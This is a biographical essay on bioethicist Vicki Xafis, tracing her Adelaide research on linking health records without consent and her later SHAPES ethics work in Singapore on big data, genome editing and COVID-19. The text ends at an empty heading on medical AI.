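# Vicki Xafis: from consent research in Australia to big data and AI ethics in Singapore

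## What led Vicki Xafis from language teaching to research ethics?

Vicki Xafis is a bioethicist who works on the use of personal data in health research. Her field is data linkage, in which records about the same people from separate collections, such as hospital and death records, are joined for research. In her doctoral thesis at the University of Adelaide, *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Acceptability of Health Data Linkage* (2013), she asked whether researchers may do this without each person's consent. In *The acceptability of conducting data linkage research without obtaining consent* (2015), she reported what lay people think about it. By 2019, she was a Senior Research Fellow at the National University of Singapore and led SHAPES, a publicly funded ethics programme there, according to *Vicki Xafis*, a conference biography from the Australasian Association of Bioethics & Health Law.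 The SHAPES working group wrote an ethics framework for big data in health and a companion paper on medical AI.

Xafis's work in research ethics began with the narrow question of whether a researcher may link old hospital records without writing to every patient. It later moved to guidance for technologies that use such records on a far larger scale.

### An unplanned route

In the preface to the thesis, Xafis describes an unplanned career. Xafis earned a teaching qualification, taught English as a second language for many years, and only then completed a degree in linguistics, an order that seemed backward to Xafis. The title page lists a languages degree and a first-class honours degree from Monash University in Melbourne, a Cambridge diploma in teaching English as a foreign language, and a Master of Bioethics, also from Monash.

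Xafis "fell into" research ethics while working as a researcher, then took a professional job in the field while studying for the bioethics degree, and later taught medical ethics. In the preface, Xafis names no employer and gives no dates for these steps, and the title page lists the degrees without years, so it is unclear how long the language teaching lasted or at which institution Xafis first became involved in ethics. The 2019 biography mentions a background in linguistics and education but no earlier posts. The first dated event in the thesis is a conference talk in Adelaide on 31 October 2009, when the doctoral work was already under way.

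Xafis's doctorate also came about partly by chance. A place opened in a project on data linkage and vaccine safety, with the topic already fixed. Xafis admits to never having thought about the ethics of data linkage before then, but had been preoccupied for years with privacy, consent and how the law affects research.

In the preface, Xafis also describes a change of mind. Xafis began with "rigorous and unyielding" views on research ethics and the law, and attributes them to the culture of the institution where they first encountered the subject. Experience, the bioethics degree and teaching medical ethics made this approach more flexible. Xafis came to think that moral values often conflict with other important interests, and that somebody has to work out which course is the most acceptable in each case. Xafis wrote this short account in hindsight and doesn't mention a particular case that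 prompted the change. The thesis is better evidence of what this flexibility involved.

Xafis came away from language teaching convinced that people with no background in a subject can understand even very complex matters if the explanation is digestible and they have some interest in understanding it. The preface suggests that everyone has an interest in linkage because the records are their own. Xafis's conviction shaped the research, which presented the details of linkage to parents and members of a citizens' jury and found that they grasped them quickly.

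### When researchers must ask, and when they need not

What counts as strict or flexible here depends on the rules. Australia's are in the *National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research* (2025), which the National Health and Medical Research Council wrote with the Australian Research Council and Universities Australia. This edition took effect on 23 June 2026, so it is newer than the one Xafis worked with, but both start from the same principle. Respect for people includes respect for their capacity to make their own decisions, so taking part in research should be a voluntary choice based on sufficient information and adequate understanding.

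The emphasis on consent grew out of the experiments in the camps of the Second World War. The Nuremberg judges responded with ten principles for permissible medical experiments, and in 1964 the world's medical associations followed with the Declaration of Helsinki. Xafis saw the revision of the Declaration current at the time of the thesis as a turning point because it was the first to allow, under certain conditions, research on identifiable data or human tissue without consent.

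Xafis also thought that people expect too much of consent. It lets a person decide whether to take part in a study and protects researchers from sanctions they would otherwise face, but it doesn't make the study safe. In 2006, healthy volunteers who had all consented to a British trial of the antibody TGN1412 suffered severe reactions.

An ethics committee (in Singapore, an institutional review board) reviews research on people before it starts. It weighs the risks against the likely benefits and examines how the researchers plan to seek consent. NHMRC rules require a full committee to review any project with more than a low risk. Institutions may give lower-risk work a lighter review and exempt some of it altogether.

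Opt-in consent means people are included in a study only if they agree, while opt-out consent means they are included unless they object. Researchers using opt-out must still tell people about the study, leave them reasonable time and give them a way to refuse. The NHMRC allows opt-out for low-risk projects that are too large for explicit consent, if the results would suffer unless nearly everyone took part and the public interest in the work substantially outweighs the public interest in privacy. Under Commonwealth privacy law, failing to object is unlikely to count as consent to the use of health information, so researchers may also have to satisfy separate privacy guidelines.

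A waiver goes further, because nobody asks the participants and they will usually never know they were included. Only a full ethics committee can grant one for personal health information. It must be satisfied, among other things, that the risk is low, seeking consent is impracticable, there is no known or likely reason people would have refused, and the benefits justify any harm from not asking. The institution must then publish a summary of each project that received a waiver.

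The case for waiving consent is largely practical. Some patients have died or moved, writing to millions of people is expensive, and those who agree tend to differ from those who don't, which skews the results. Xafis cites a Canadian stroke registry that sought patients' consent and recruited 39.3% of 4,285 eligible people in its first phase and 50.6% of 2,823 in its second. The resulting samples were biased.

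Xafis's discussion of opt-out in the thesis already shows the flexibility of the later work. Xafis argued that opt-out deserved consideration for some kinds of research, although the edition of the National Statement then in force gave no guidance on it. The current edition has a full set of conditions for it. For very large linkages, Xafis had doubts even about opt-out, since researchers might fail to reach everyone and would need a reliable way to keep objectors' records out.

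Xafis's change of mind did not extend to "unspecified" consent, which Australian rules also recognise and by which a person agrees to the use of their data in any future research. She rejected it because the National Statement requires participants to have an adequate understanding of the research, and nobody can have that for a study that has not yet been designed. She also suspected that unspecified consent served institutions more than participants. NHMRC still accepts it and holds that the limited information it is based on can be enough.

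### One patient's records

Suppose a woman is treated for lung cancer in hospital and later dies. A researcher who wants to know how long patients like her survive must link her hospital record to her death record. Best practice is to separate the tasks so that the people who match identities never see the health data and the researchers never see who the patients are. Xafis describes the procedure as follows.

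Each collection has a data custodian, the organisation responsible for it. The hospital's custodian can see the woman's name, date of birth, address and medical history. The custodian of the death register can see her name and the facts of her death. Both send a linkage organisation her identifying details and an encrypted record number, but nothing about her health.

The linkage organisation compares the two sets of details and concludes, with some confidence, that they belong to one person. It gives the woman a random code, called the linkage key. Its staff know that she appears in both collections, but not what she was ill with or what she died of.

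The key then goes back to the custodians with the encrypted record numbers. Each custodian finds the woman's record, attaches the key to the health data and removes her name. The researcher receives one file from the hospital and one from the death register, and joins the records whose keys match. The researcher sees a code, a course of treatment and a death, perhaps with an age and a postcode. This is de-identified data, from which names and other direct identifiers have been removed.

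Consent is an issue even though the researcher never learns who the woman was. Australia had no single patient number across all its health records, so the linkage organisation could make a key only from names and birth dates, and those details leave the hospital without the woman's knowledge. Berry (2013), in *Postmarketing Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Data Linkage*, says this step is why a waiver is needed, and adds that some ethics committees and custodians still insisted on informed consent.

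### VALiD and the four supervisors

Berry and Xafis were doctoral students on the same project, Vaccine Assessment Using Linked Data (VALiD). It began in late 2008 to find out whether linking national and state records to check vaccine safety was feasible and whether people would accept it. *Process trumps potential public good* (Duszynski, Pratt and colleagues, 2019), which Xafis co-authored, explains why such linkage was wanted. Trials before licensing are too small and too short to catch rare or delayed reactions, and they usually leave out infants and pregnant women. After licensing, regulators rely mainly on reports that doctors and families choose to send in. Many reactions go unreported, and without a reliable count of the doses given, nobody can work out a reaction rate. Linking the national childhood immunisation register to hospital records would supply counts of both reactions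 and doses.

Another recent reason was that in 2007 Australia had added new vaccines against human papillomavirus and rotavirus, a cause of diarrhoea in children, to its national programme. An earlier rotavirus vaccine had left the American market because of an increased risk of bowel obstruction.

The money came from the Australian Research Council's Linkage Projects scheme, where "linkage" refers to partnerships between universities and outside bodies, not to linking records. The grant's catalogue entry, Research Data Australia's *Can and should we link data at a national level?*, lists $454,232 for July 2008 to December 2013, although Duszynski and colleagues write that their grant ended in 2010. The health departments of South Australia and New South Wales and two surveillance units for vaccine reactions and childhood illness added money or help in kind.

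VALiD had four parts:

- a trial of whether linkage could work at national level;
- a comparison of linkage with existing ways of detecting vaccine reactions;
- a randomised trial of opt-in against opt-out consent, which was Berry's doctorate and in which 21% of families took part under opt-in and 96% under opt-out;
- a study of the legal, ethical and social questions, which was Xafis's.

The first part ran into the obstacles that the fourth was examining. Duszynski and colleagues count 21 authorisations from 18 agencies, and 12 ethics approvals. The team first asked the federal government for immunisation data in August 2008, and the linkage agency received them in May 2013, three months after the date on Xafis's thesis. Xafis used the delay as evidence that research the rules permit can still stall in practice. Not every agency followed the standard procedure. For the immunisation register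 and one Queensland hospital service, the linkage agency received names and health data together and separated them itself, so patients' protection there depended on divisions within a single organisation.

Four academics supervised the thesis. The vaccine problem came from Michael Gold, of the university's paediatrics department and the Women's and Children's Hospital in Adelaide, who was the study's principal investigator and chaired its main advisory committee. Annette Braunack-Mayer, one of the chief investigators on the grant, chaired the committee on consent, which could comment on the materials Xafis designed for interviewees and jurors. Garrett Cullity appears in the thesis only as a supervisor, not as a member of any VALiD committee, and the acknowledgements do not describe his role.

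Colin Thomson, of the University of Wollongong, sat on both the main committee and the consent committee. His subject was research ethics and the law around it, and PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, credits him as co-author of papers on vulnerability and respect in human research. He was also second author, after Xafis, of "Legal impediments to data linkage", which the *Journal of Law and Medicine* published in 2011. Their co-authors were Braunack-Mayer, Gold and the project manager, Katherine Duszynski. The paper is the fourth chapter of Xafis's thesis and was the only publication from the thesis by the time Xafis submitted it.

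## What did the Adelaide research find about using health records without consent?

### The moral argument

In the thesis, Xafis argues that researchers may sometimes link people's records without asking them, but first concedes that patients lose some privacy when a hospital sends their names and birth dates to a linkage organisation. Xafis calls the loss "temporary", because the organisation needs these details only until it has made the linkage key. But staff who receive a name from a breast cancer register still learn that the person has had breast cancer, even if no medical notes come with it.

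Xafis took other objections seriously. Patients give information to doctors in confidence, and may become less candid if they learn that it is shared. Not giving people a choice takes away some of their control over their lives and can look disrespectful.

Xafis's answer draws on responsive communitarianism, a 1990s school of thought associated with Amitai Etzioni, which holds that personal autonomy and the common good conflict and that neither automatically takes priority. Privacy is then one value among several, and how much its loss matters depends partly on who controls the data. A state can ban all further use of personal data, which prevents harm but yields no knowledge. It can allow unlimited use, which helps research but exposes people to discrimination or worse. Or it can allow use under strict laws and procedures without giving individuals a say. Data linkage falls under this third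 option, and Xafis thought that strong outside controls reduced the need for individual ones such as consent.

Estonia was the cautionary example of too much data protection. After a 2003 data protection law, the authorities barred researchers from linking the cancer register to death records, and cancer survival figures became unreliable. In 2006 the regulator would not even let researchers ask health survey participants for consent to future use of their data.

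Xafis rejected critics' view that cost and delay are merely practical reasons for skipping consent, because the money and years spent seeking consent are lost to research that could improve treatment. Xafis limited this argument, however, calling it "morally reprehensible" to give up privacy solely to advance science. Xafis also gave little weight to the complaint that people who refuse to take part still enjoy the benefits, and thought the real harm from refusals was that they make the results less reliable.

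Xafis concluded that using data without consent is justifiable when:

- the benefits are clear and substantial;
- harm is improbable;
- there is no practicable alternative.

Respect for people also requires openness. When services first collect people's details, they should explain how researchers may later use that information, and governments should discuss such uses in public. Xafis wrote that the practice becomes morally acceptable only when citizens and governments share an understanding of why it is needed. But Xafis thought Australians probably knew little about linkage and that few services gave such notice. Much of the linkage already under way in Australia therefore did not meet that standard.

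### Lawful, but slow

Australian law already allowed linkage without consent. According to Xafis, the obstacles were the complexity of privacy legislation and people's strict interpretation of it. The 2011 paper "Legal impediments to data linkage" examined these problems while the federal government was amending the legislation. Hutchings, Loomes and colleagues (2021) explain in *A systematic literature review of attitudes towards secondary use and sharing* that two sets of binding guidelines under the Privacy Act cover research where consent is impractical, one for personal information from federal agencies and the other for health information more generally. States also have their own privacy laws, and some data collections have separate statutes.

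By law, officials could release information from the childhood immunisation register for research only if it identified nobody, which made it useless for matching records. The VALiD team therefore needed a Public Interest Certificate, a signed exemption from that restriction. Duszynski and colleagues write that the project passed through four levels of review before officials agreed in principle in February 2011, and the certificate took another 14 months. The first linked data were ready in August 2014, six years after the initial request.

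Western Australia withdrew in December 2015, citing legal limits on releasing hospital data, after the team had obtained six approvals there. Direct costs were almost $126,000, and the team estimated that the approvals also took a year of one researcher's time. Duszynski and colleagues concluded that linkage was possible but too slow for routine checks on vaccines, and asked for a single application process. This is the applicants' account, and the agencies may have had reasons for caution that it leaves out, but a safety check that takes six years is of little use to a parent deciding about a new vaccine.

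### Asking parents by post

The cheapest way to ask a large population for consent is by letter. Berry, Ryan and colleagues, including Xafis, tested this in the VALiD trial (*Parent perspectives on consent for the linkage of data*, 2013). They wrote to 1,129 families with babies born at one South Australian hospital in 2009, explaining a plan to link immunisation and hospital records. Half had four weeks to opt in, and 21% did. The other half had four weeks to opt out, and 96% stayed in.

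Interviewers then telephoned 1,026 of the parents. About four-fifths of each group remembered receiving the information and about three-fifths said they had read it. Only 43% of the opt-in group and 39% of the opt-out group could correctly say which records the researchers wanted to link.

The 96% is therefore weak evidence of agreement. These families took no action, and many of them didn't know what was being proposed. Parents who had actively opted in knew more, but only 60% of them named the right records. The researchers concluded that neither kind of letter could realistically secure informed consent for a population-wide programme.

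### Twenty-six interviews

Xafis wanted to know what parents would think once somebody had explained linkage to them in person. From the trial, 763 parents had agreed to further contact. Xafis made 476 calls to recruit 26 of them, 20 women and six men aged 24 to 41, and interviewed each for 45 to 90 minutes between June and September 2010. Most knew little about linkage at the outset, and many took it to mean doctors sharing files with each other. Xafis explained the separation of tasks with a diagram, then described four imaginary studies:

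- **Lung cancer:** researchers want the hospital, cancer and death records of several thousand people, to see whether living beside busy roads is connected with the disease.
- **Ambulances:** researchers want records on about 300,000 people, to see whether response times affect survival after cardiac arrest.
- **Violence:** researchers want to join about 50,000 psychiatric hospital records to police reports.
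- **Work stress:** researchers want to join 100,000 stress claims to employment histories, on behalf of WorkCover, the agency that deals with workplace injury.

In the work stress study, the researchers would do the linking themselves, so they would see names. Independent experts would do the linking in the other studies. The table gives the participants' final preferences.

| Study | Consent should be sought | Consent need not be sought | Notification only |
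|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lung cancer | 35% (9) | 58% (15) | 8% (2) |
| 2. Ambulances | 19% (5) | 73% (19) | 8% (2) |
| 3. Violence | 15% (4) | 85% (22) | 0% (0) |
| 4. Work stress | 69% (18) | 12% (3) | 19% (5) |

Xafis had expected most people to want to give specific consent, even for de-identified data. For the lung cancer study, 20 of the 26 participants wanted this at first. Eleven of them later decided consent was not needed, and three more did so but then changed back. Some admitted they had first answered out of habit, because they thought most things required consent. When they later reached the violence study, 21 of the 26 immediately said consent was unnecessary and did not change their minds.

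The most common reason people gave for not requiring consent in the lung cancer study, cited by 12 people, was that the data would be de-identified. One woman said of such a record, "It's A or B or a number, it's not actually a person." Another said that even if her husband were the researcher, he wouldn't know the record was hers. Nine people cited the benefits. Those who wanted consent most often mentioned a right to choose and knowing what was going on.

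The 85% for the violence study should be read cautiously because, as Xafis notes, consent "was not given as an option" in this scenario. Participants may have been choosing between a study without consent and no study at all. One participant quoted in the thesis couldn't see why the researchers couldn't ask. Fifteen people cited the study's benefits, and some of them were thinking of community safety. Xafis also found that some participants did not appreciate that psychiatric patients are owed the same protection as anyone else.

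### Why the work stress study was different

Most participants objected to researchers handling names. Ten said consent would protect people from the possible effects of the research, nine said researchers need consent if they see identifiable data, and seven said researchers need it if they link the data. Some worried that a member of the research team might know them. By this stage a few were using the phrase "separation of tasks" themselves.

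Xafis attributes the reversal mainly to the missing linkage organisation. But the scenario also added employment records, and seven people said that consent was necessary once data came from outside health. Xafis accepts elsewhere in the paper that it is unclear which change caused the concern. Few people asked for consent in the violence study, which also used records from outside health, and this suggests that such records don't always cause concern. But police reports probably felt remote to most of these parents, whereas nearly everyone has an employer. A fifth scenario, with the same employment records and an independent linkage organisation, would have separated the two explanations.

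Participants' general comments about privacy support both explanations. In the thesis, Xafis reports that half of them valued privacy because it let them decide which sides of themselves to show to whom. One disliked the idea of somebody combining different areas of her life into a single picture. Researchers who had people's names, health claims and work histories could do this.

### Did the interviews steer people?

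Whenever participants wanted researchers to seek consent, Xafis raised the time and money it would take, the low participation that might spoil the results, and the security of the data, then asked whether they still wanted it. The paper describes no matching arguments put to people who said consent was unnecessary. This one-sided pressure could by itself have moved people towards accepting research without consent, and 11 people did move that way on the lung cancer study.

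Xafis acknowledged this in the thesis, giving an excerpt as an example of "less than optimal" technique. In it, Xafis tells a participant that the type of information "obviously" made a big difference to the participant's view, and the participant partly agrees before explaining that it hadn't. Xafis also pointed out that participants often corrected rephrasings of their views, and Xafis believed that they changed their minds because they understood the facts better.

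The work stress study partly tested whether people were saying whatever they thought would be welcome. If they were, they should have kept waiving consent, but 15 asked for it at once and held to that. This is good evidence that they could resist pressure and were following the details. It doesn't show how many would have changed their minds about the lung cancer study if Xafis had only explained it.

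The sample raises other doubts. All the participants came from one hospital's trial, 17 of the 26 had a university qualification, and the trial had excluded mothers in prison and those whose babies had died or spent two weeks or more in intensive care. Xafis chose half the sample from parents who had allowed linkage in the trial and half from parents who had prevented it, but the thesis's list of participants shows that all 26 had done so by not returning a form. Nobody had actively opted out, so the people with the firmest objections may be missing.

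Xafis replies that qualitative research is meant to generalise only to the phenomenon under study, not to a population, and that most of those who declined probably did so for family reasons or couldn't be reached. The first point is fair, so the percentages in the table shouldn't be read as estimates of public opinion.

A much larger Australian survey by King and colleagues seems to contradict the interviews. In it, 92% of respondents wanted researchers to seek consent before using health information for anything but treatment. Xafis attributes the difference to what each group had heard. King's respondents were thinking about electronic health records and had been warned that de-identified data can be traced back to a person. Xafis's participants had heard that the linkage process and the rules did not permit this. Her explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the interview result depends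 on an assurance that researchers have since come to doubt.

### What larger groups preferred

Xafis's interviews offered consent, no consent or notification, but did not list opt-out as a separate choice. Opt-out was the most popular answer when researchers did offer it. In the telephone interviews for the VALiD trial, 40% of parents preferred opt-out, 30% no consent and 24% opt-in. Berry, Gold and colleagues (2012), in *Public perspectives on consent for the linkage of data*, found almost the same split among 2,002 South Australian households in 2011. Of these households, 96.4% supported linkage for vaccine safety. Even among Xafis's participants, seven of the 15 who insisted on consent for the work stress study meant opt-out.

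VALiD also held a citizens' jury in Adelaide in March 2011 to consider when linkage for vaccine safety is acceptable. In a citizens' jury, a small, mixed group of members of the public hears from experts, questions them and deliberates. Eighteen people agreed to take part and 16 did, nine women and seven men aged 24 to 68. Xafis gave them the same 12 questions before and after the jury, on topics such as de-identified data, trust in privacy law and giving up some privacy for the common good. They could answer yes, no, not sure or "under certain circumstances". Xafis reports that the jurors learned from the process and that some of their views shifted. Because there were so few jurors, the questionnaires are better evidence that information changes minds than of what South Australians think.

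### Has public support held?

Later Australian studies still show support for research with health data, but less support for dropping consent altogether. In a 2016 survey of 919 Australian hospital patients, included in a review by Hutchings and colleagues, 54% preferred opt-out and 28% opt-in. Commercial use is more contentious. In *Exploring the Public Interest in and Social Licence*, Braunack-Mayer, Street and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,537 Australians and found that 52% to 58% would let government share their health data with private companies. A similar proportion wanted opt-in consent.

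General practitioner (GP) records, which can cover decades of a patient's life, have been the most difficult case. Annette Braunack-Mayer, one of Xafis's supervisors, has led much of this work. *Community views on the secondary use of general practice data* (Braunack-Mayer, Adams and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 2,604 people, of whom only 36% broadly agreed with sharing these records for research. Three-quarters accepted linking them to other health records for specific research purposes, but only 30% to 36% accepted links to education, social services or criminal justice data. Support for sharing was far below the 85% who waived consent for the violence study, although Xafis's participants were considering hospital records and a study with an obvious purpose. Like King's respondents, the people surveyed had heard that somebody might still identify them.

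The same researchers also ran four focus groups that nearly repeated what Xafis did in the interviews. Almost everyone began by choosing opt-in. A moderator then explained that opt-in can make very large collections impracticable and their results untrustworthy. In two groups nobody changed their mind, in one everybody switched to a waiver, and in the other most people moved that way. So explaining the drawbacks of requiring consent does persuade some people, but how many seems to vary widely between groups.

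People became more supportive when they had more time and information. *Placing conditions on sharing general practice data for research* (Braunack-Mayer, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports on two juries of 20 people each, held in Sydney and Melbourne in 2023. The share of jurors willing to let university researchers have their GP data rose from 31% before the juries to 90% afterwards. Both juries still chose opt-out over a waiver, though they recognised that a waiver would probably give researchers more and better data. They also wanted clear information for patients, strong penalties for misuse and independent oversight.

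After learning more, jurors were less willing to allow some kinds of data linkage. The share willing to link GP data to criminal justice records fell from 46% to 38%, and to education records from 62% to 51%. After several days of presentations and discussion, only half the jurors said they understood how datasets could be linked, which fits poorly with Xafis's finding that people grasp the process quickly.

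## What did Xafis do at the National University of Singapore, and with whom?

### Speaking with parents of seriously ill children

Between the doctorate and Singapore, Xafis was affiliated with the Sydney Children's Hospitals Network, according to the 2015 paper about the Adelaide interviews. No source gives the title of that post or its start date, and a paper from April 2015 still lists Xafis at an Adelaide address, in the university's obstetrics and gynaecology discipline.

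The April paper came out of work with Dominic Wilkinson, a specialist in newborn intensive care and director of medical ethics at Oxford's Uehiro Centre. When infants die in intensive care, doctors and parents have usually decided beforehand to limit treatment. In *What information do parents need when facing end-of-life decisions for their child?*, Xafis, Wilkinson and Sullivan (2015) examined what written information would help parents at that point. They searched the literature in late 2012, while Xafis was finishing the thesis, and drew on 58 studies.

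Parents complained mostly about information. Doctors told them too little, used jargon or contradicted each other, and some parents didn't know what to ask. Parents wanted plain, honest explanations, enough time, and some hope even when the outlook was bad. The team did not grade the studies for quality, and fathers' views may be under-represented, so the review is more useful for identifying what parents may need than for estimating how many of them need it.

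The findings went into *Caring Decisions*, a handbook and website for parents. In *A good resource for parents, but will clinicians use it?*, Delany, Xafis and colleagues (2017) interviewed 18 staff at the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne about the handbook, including nine nurses and five doctors. All were willing to give it to parents, and staff also saw it as a guide to what they should raise with families. The interviews also revealed a practical problem, which was deciding who should give parents the handbook and when. Whether clinicians will use it is still uncertain, because the interviewer, a clinical ethicist at the hospital, knew some of the staff, and people who say they are willing to use a handbook may not do so on the ward.

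Xafis and Wilkinson published another paper together in 2019, on whether patients hear what doctors mean. It is listed among the publications on the *SHAPES* page of the NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics.

### The move to Singapore

The January 2017 paper still lists the Sydney network as an affiliation, probably Xafis's, since the other authors worked in Melbourne and Oxford. The first trace of Xafis in Singapore is *What's the Big Deal About Big Data*, an undated article for the university's medical community in which Schaefer, Labude and Xafis describe a SHAPES project on big data as newly begun. SHAPES held its first event on the subject in March 2018. Xafis therefore probably moved in 2017 or early 2018, but no source gives the date or the reason.

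By 2019 Xafis was Programme Leader of SHAPES (Science, Health and Policy-relevant Ethics in Singapore), according to the Australasian Association of Bioethics & Health Law biography. SHAPES is a programme of the Centre for Biomedical Ethics (CBmE), which belongs to the university's medical school. The National Medical Research Council, part of the Ministry of Health, funds SHAPES. The programme holds workshops, writes guidance, trains people, and advises clinicians who do research, members of ethics committees, regulators and policymakers.

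### The big data working group

SHAPES opened the project with an invitation-only symposium on 5 and 6 March 2018, and a working group met at CBmE over the next three days. Xafis, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *An Ethics Framework for Big Data in Health and Research*, list its 12 members:

| Member | Institution | Department or field |
|---|---|---|
| E Shyong Tai (co-chair) | National University Hospital and NUS | Endocrinology and public health |
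| Graeme Laurie (co-chair) | University of Edinburgh | Law |
| Angela Ballantyne | University of Otago | Primary health care |
| Iain Brassington | University of Manchester | Social ethics and policy |
| Markus Labude | NUS | Biomedical ethics |
| Hannah Yeefen Lim | Nanyang Technological University | Business law |
| Wendy Lipworth | University of Sydney | Health ethics |
| Tamra Lysaght | NUS | Biomedical ethics |
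| Owen Schaefer | NUS | Biomedical ethics |
| Cameron Stewart | University of Sydney | Law |
| Shirley Sun | Nanyang Technological University | Social sciences |
| Vicki Xafis | NUS | Biomedical ethics |

Most of the group worked in ethics or law. Only Tai had a hospital post, and nobody came from a computing or data science department, although they were writing partly for data scientists.

Outside readers first saw the drafts at a SHAPES conference on 30 November and 1 December 2018. After each talk, the audience of specialists, clinician researchers and government officials wrote down what the authors should cover. The group revised the text, sent it to seven experts in Argentina, Australia, Britain, Singapore and the United States, and then revised it again. The Framework, a set of values with a procedure for weighing them, appeared in the *Asian Bioethics Review* in October 2019 with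 Xafis as first author.

That met the end-of-2019 deadline given in the early article for the final version. A public consultation was also due by March, but Xafis and colleagues mention only the conference and the invited experts in their account of the feedback. The omission is surprising because Xafis led the project and her doctorate had consisted largely of asking lay people what they thought, though CBmE was about to question members of the public in a separate study.

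In January 2021 Xafis, Laurie, Ballantyne, Labude, Lysaght and Schaefer ran two online workshops in which people practised applying the Framework to cases. Lysaght, Chan and colleagues later used the Framework to develop a Singapore code on health data, described in *An ethical code for collecting, using and transferring sensitive health data* (2023). They asked a panel to turn its 16 values into workable statements. The panel dropped privacy and reasonableness, kept the other 14, and renamed justice. Because Lysaght had belonged to the working group, the code was more a continuation of the group's work by one of its members than an independent adoption of the Framework.

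### What researchers think of ethics committees

Xafis also supervised a survey on ethics review (Labude, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *Correction*). Labude, Shen and colleagues describe it as the first study of how Singapore's researchers see their ethics committees (2020, *Perspectives of Singaporean biomedical researchers and research support staff*).

Respondents to the anonymous online survey rated 45 statements about committees twice on a scale from 1 to 7, first for how much each quality mattered to their doing their best work and then for how well it described the committee they knew best. Seventy-one people finished the survey, 53 investigators and 18 support staff. The table gives the average ratings for six of the statements.

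| Quality of the committee | Importance | Actual committee |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews applications promptly | 6.63 | 3.80 |
| Upholds participants' rights while helping research along | 6.59 | 4.53 |
| Acts as an ally, not a hurdle | 6.40 | 3.76 |
| Treats protecting participants as its main function | 6.39 | 5.79 |
| Applies suitably flexible consent standards | 6.24 | 3.92 |
| Has more than one lay member | 4.51 | 4.83 |

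Respondents generally accepted ethics review itself but were unhappy with its speed and the way it was conducted. Of the 98 who answered a general question about it, 86% said it helped to protect participants, and 74% said it helped to build or keep public trust. People with experience of studies that use only data, with no patient contact, rated their committees lower than other respondents did on 12 statements. This is consistent with VALiD's long wait for approvals.

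Respondents rated lay membership as the least important quality of a committee, and it was the only quality that committees had more of than respondents thought necessary. Xafis's Adelaide research had been based on a much higher opinion of lay people's judgement.

Nobody knows how many people received the invitation, so the response rate can't be calculated, and researchers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Only five respondents sat on a committee. The committees may deserve their low marks for promptness, but poor applications could also explain the delays, and the survey results don't show which was responsible.

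### Sharing health data after two breaches

The other Singapore study was closer to the Adelaide interviews. It was about precision medicine, which uses genetic and other data to fit treatment to each patient and needs the records of very large numbers of people. For *Who is watching the watchdog?* (2020), Lysaght, Ballantyne and colleagues held seven focus groups (five in English, one in Mandarin and one in Malay) with 62 Singapore citizens and permanent residents between May and July 2019. A market research firm ran the discussions, and Lysaght and Xafis did most of the transcript coding.

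Two recent data breaches had given Singaporeans reason to be wary. Hackers had accessed 1.6 million patient records at SingHealth, one of the three public healthcare groups, and somebody had leaked more than 14,000 names from the country's HIV registry. Participants often brought up both cases without prompting.

In introductory videos, the organisers told participants that researchers would receive de-identified data, but that a code would allow somebody to trace a record back to its owner if necessary, and that a breach was possible. Xafis's Adelaide interviewees had heard a more reassuring account. The Singapore groups still broadly supported sharing data with universities and hospitals at home and abroad, on condition that the research was worthwhile and the data secure. This is better evidence than the Adelaide interviews that people can still support data sharing after hearing the risks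 described frankly.

Participants worried most about people with stigmatised conditions such as HIV or mental illness. They disagreed about genetic data, which some feared insurers or employers would use against them. They were also divided on consent. Many expected researchers to notify them or ask first, and some cited Singapore's data protection law. Many others were content to let the institution holding the data decide who deserved access. They said they would trust the Ministry of Health with the data, although some recognised that it had been responsible for data exposed in the breaches.

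They also suggested an oversight body for data sharing. Singapore has since established independent oversight, according to the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health's *Public attitudes for genomic policy brief*, which cites the focus groups.

The firm recruited through advertisements on sites such as Facebook and gave each participant a S$50 voucher, a method unlikely to attract the people most protective of their data. Forty-nine participants were ethnic Chinese, so the study provides little evidence about the Malay and Indian minorities. Although the facilitators repeatedly stressed that the data would be de-identified, participants regularly went back to talking about personal information. Some of those who accepted the sharing of de-identified data may not have fully understood what it was.

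Xafis was the last author of *Perceptions of ‘Precision’ and ‘Personalised’ Medicine in Singapore and Associated Ethical Issues* (Ong, Ling and colleagues, 2021). The paper warns that programmes use different names for this kind of medicine, which may confuse the public and weaken trust.

### Genome editing and COVID-19

SHAPES used the same format for gene-modifying technologies, with a symposium in Singapore on 29 and 30 April 2019 and a working group meeting from 1 to 3 May. Several of the resulting papers concern germline genome editing, which alters the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in ways that later generations inherit. Schaefer, Labude, Xafis and two colleagues took the firmest position in the title of a 2020 paper, "International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed". Xafis also co-wrote a paper on the conditions surrounding the first genome-edited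 babies, and a 2021 paper that considers a moratorium, binding law and "an informed adaptive consensus" as ways to govern the technique. Xafis was first author of another 2021 paper, which examines the technique from political, ethical and social perspectives.

In 2020 Xafis published two papers on COVID-19 in the *Asian Bioethics Review*. "What is Inconvenient for You is Life-saving for Me", which Xafis wrote alone, deals with how health inequities played out during the pandemic. "The Perfect Moral Storm", written with four colleagues, covers a wider range of ethical questions. The NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics lists these papers among the programme's publications.

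### After 2021

The last SHAPES event that names Xafis is a webinar on 5 February 2021 about the ethics committee survey. That September, *Trust and Trade-Offs in Sharing Data for Precision Medicine* (Lysaght, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2021), which reports a national survey about data sharing, still gave a CBmE address for Xafis. None of these sources mentions a later post or a departure.

Xafis has continued to publish with colleagues from Singapore. *Two kinds of embryo research* (Savulescu, Labude and colleagues, 2022) has seven authors, including Xafis, and *Trustworthy Governance of Genomic and Health-Related Data* (Ballantyne, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026) has eight, again including Xafis. Both papers are in NUS Medicine's *Staff Publications*, but that doesn't show that Xafis was at the university, because staff there co-wrote them.

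The 2026 paper brings together the Singapore research on precision medicine. Ballantyne and colleagues argue that precision medicine's social licence, meaning public acceptance of it as legitimate beyond its being legal, depends on public benefit, fairness, accountability and transparency, and that consent matters but is not enough without these. They found that social licence hardly changed whether people agreed to each study separately or gave broad consent, a single agreement that covers future studies within limits.

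Broad consent is close to the "unspecified" consent that Xafis had rejected in the thesis. Public acceptance doesn't answer Xafis's objection, since people can accept an arrangement without understanding what they have agreed to. A comparison between two kinds of consent also doesn't show how Singaporeans would react if researchers asked for none.

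## How did work on consent lead to guidance on big data and medical AI?

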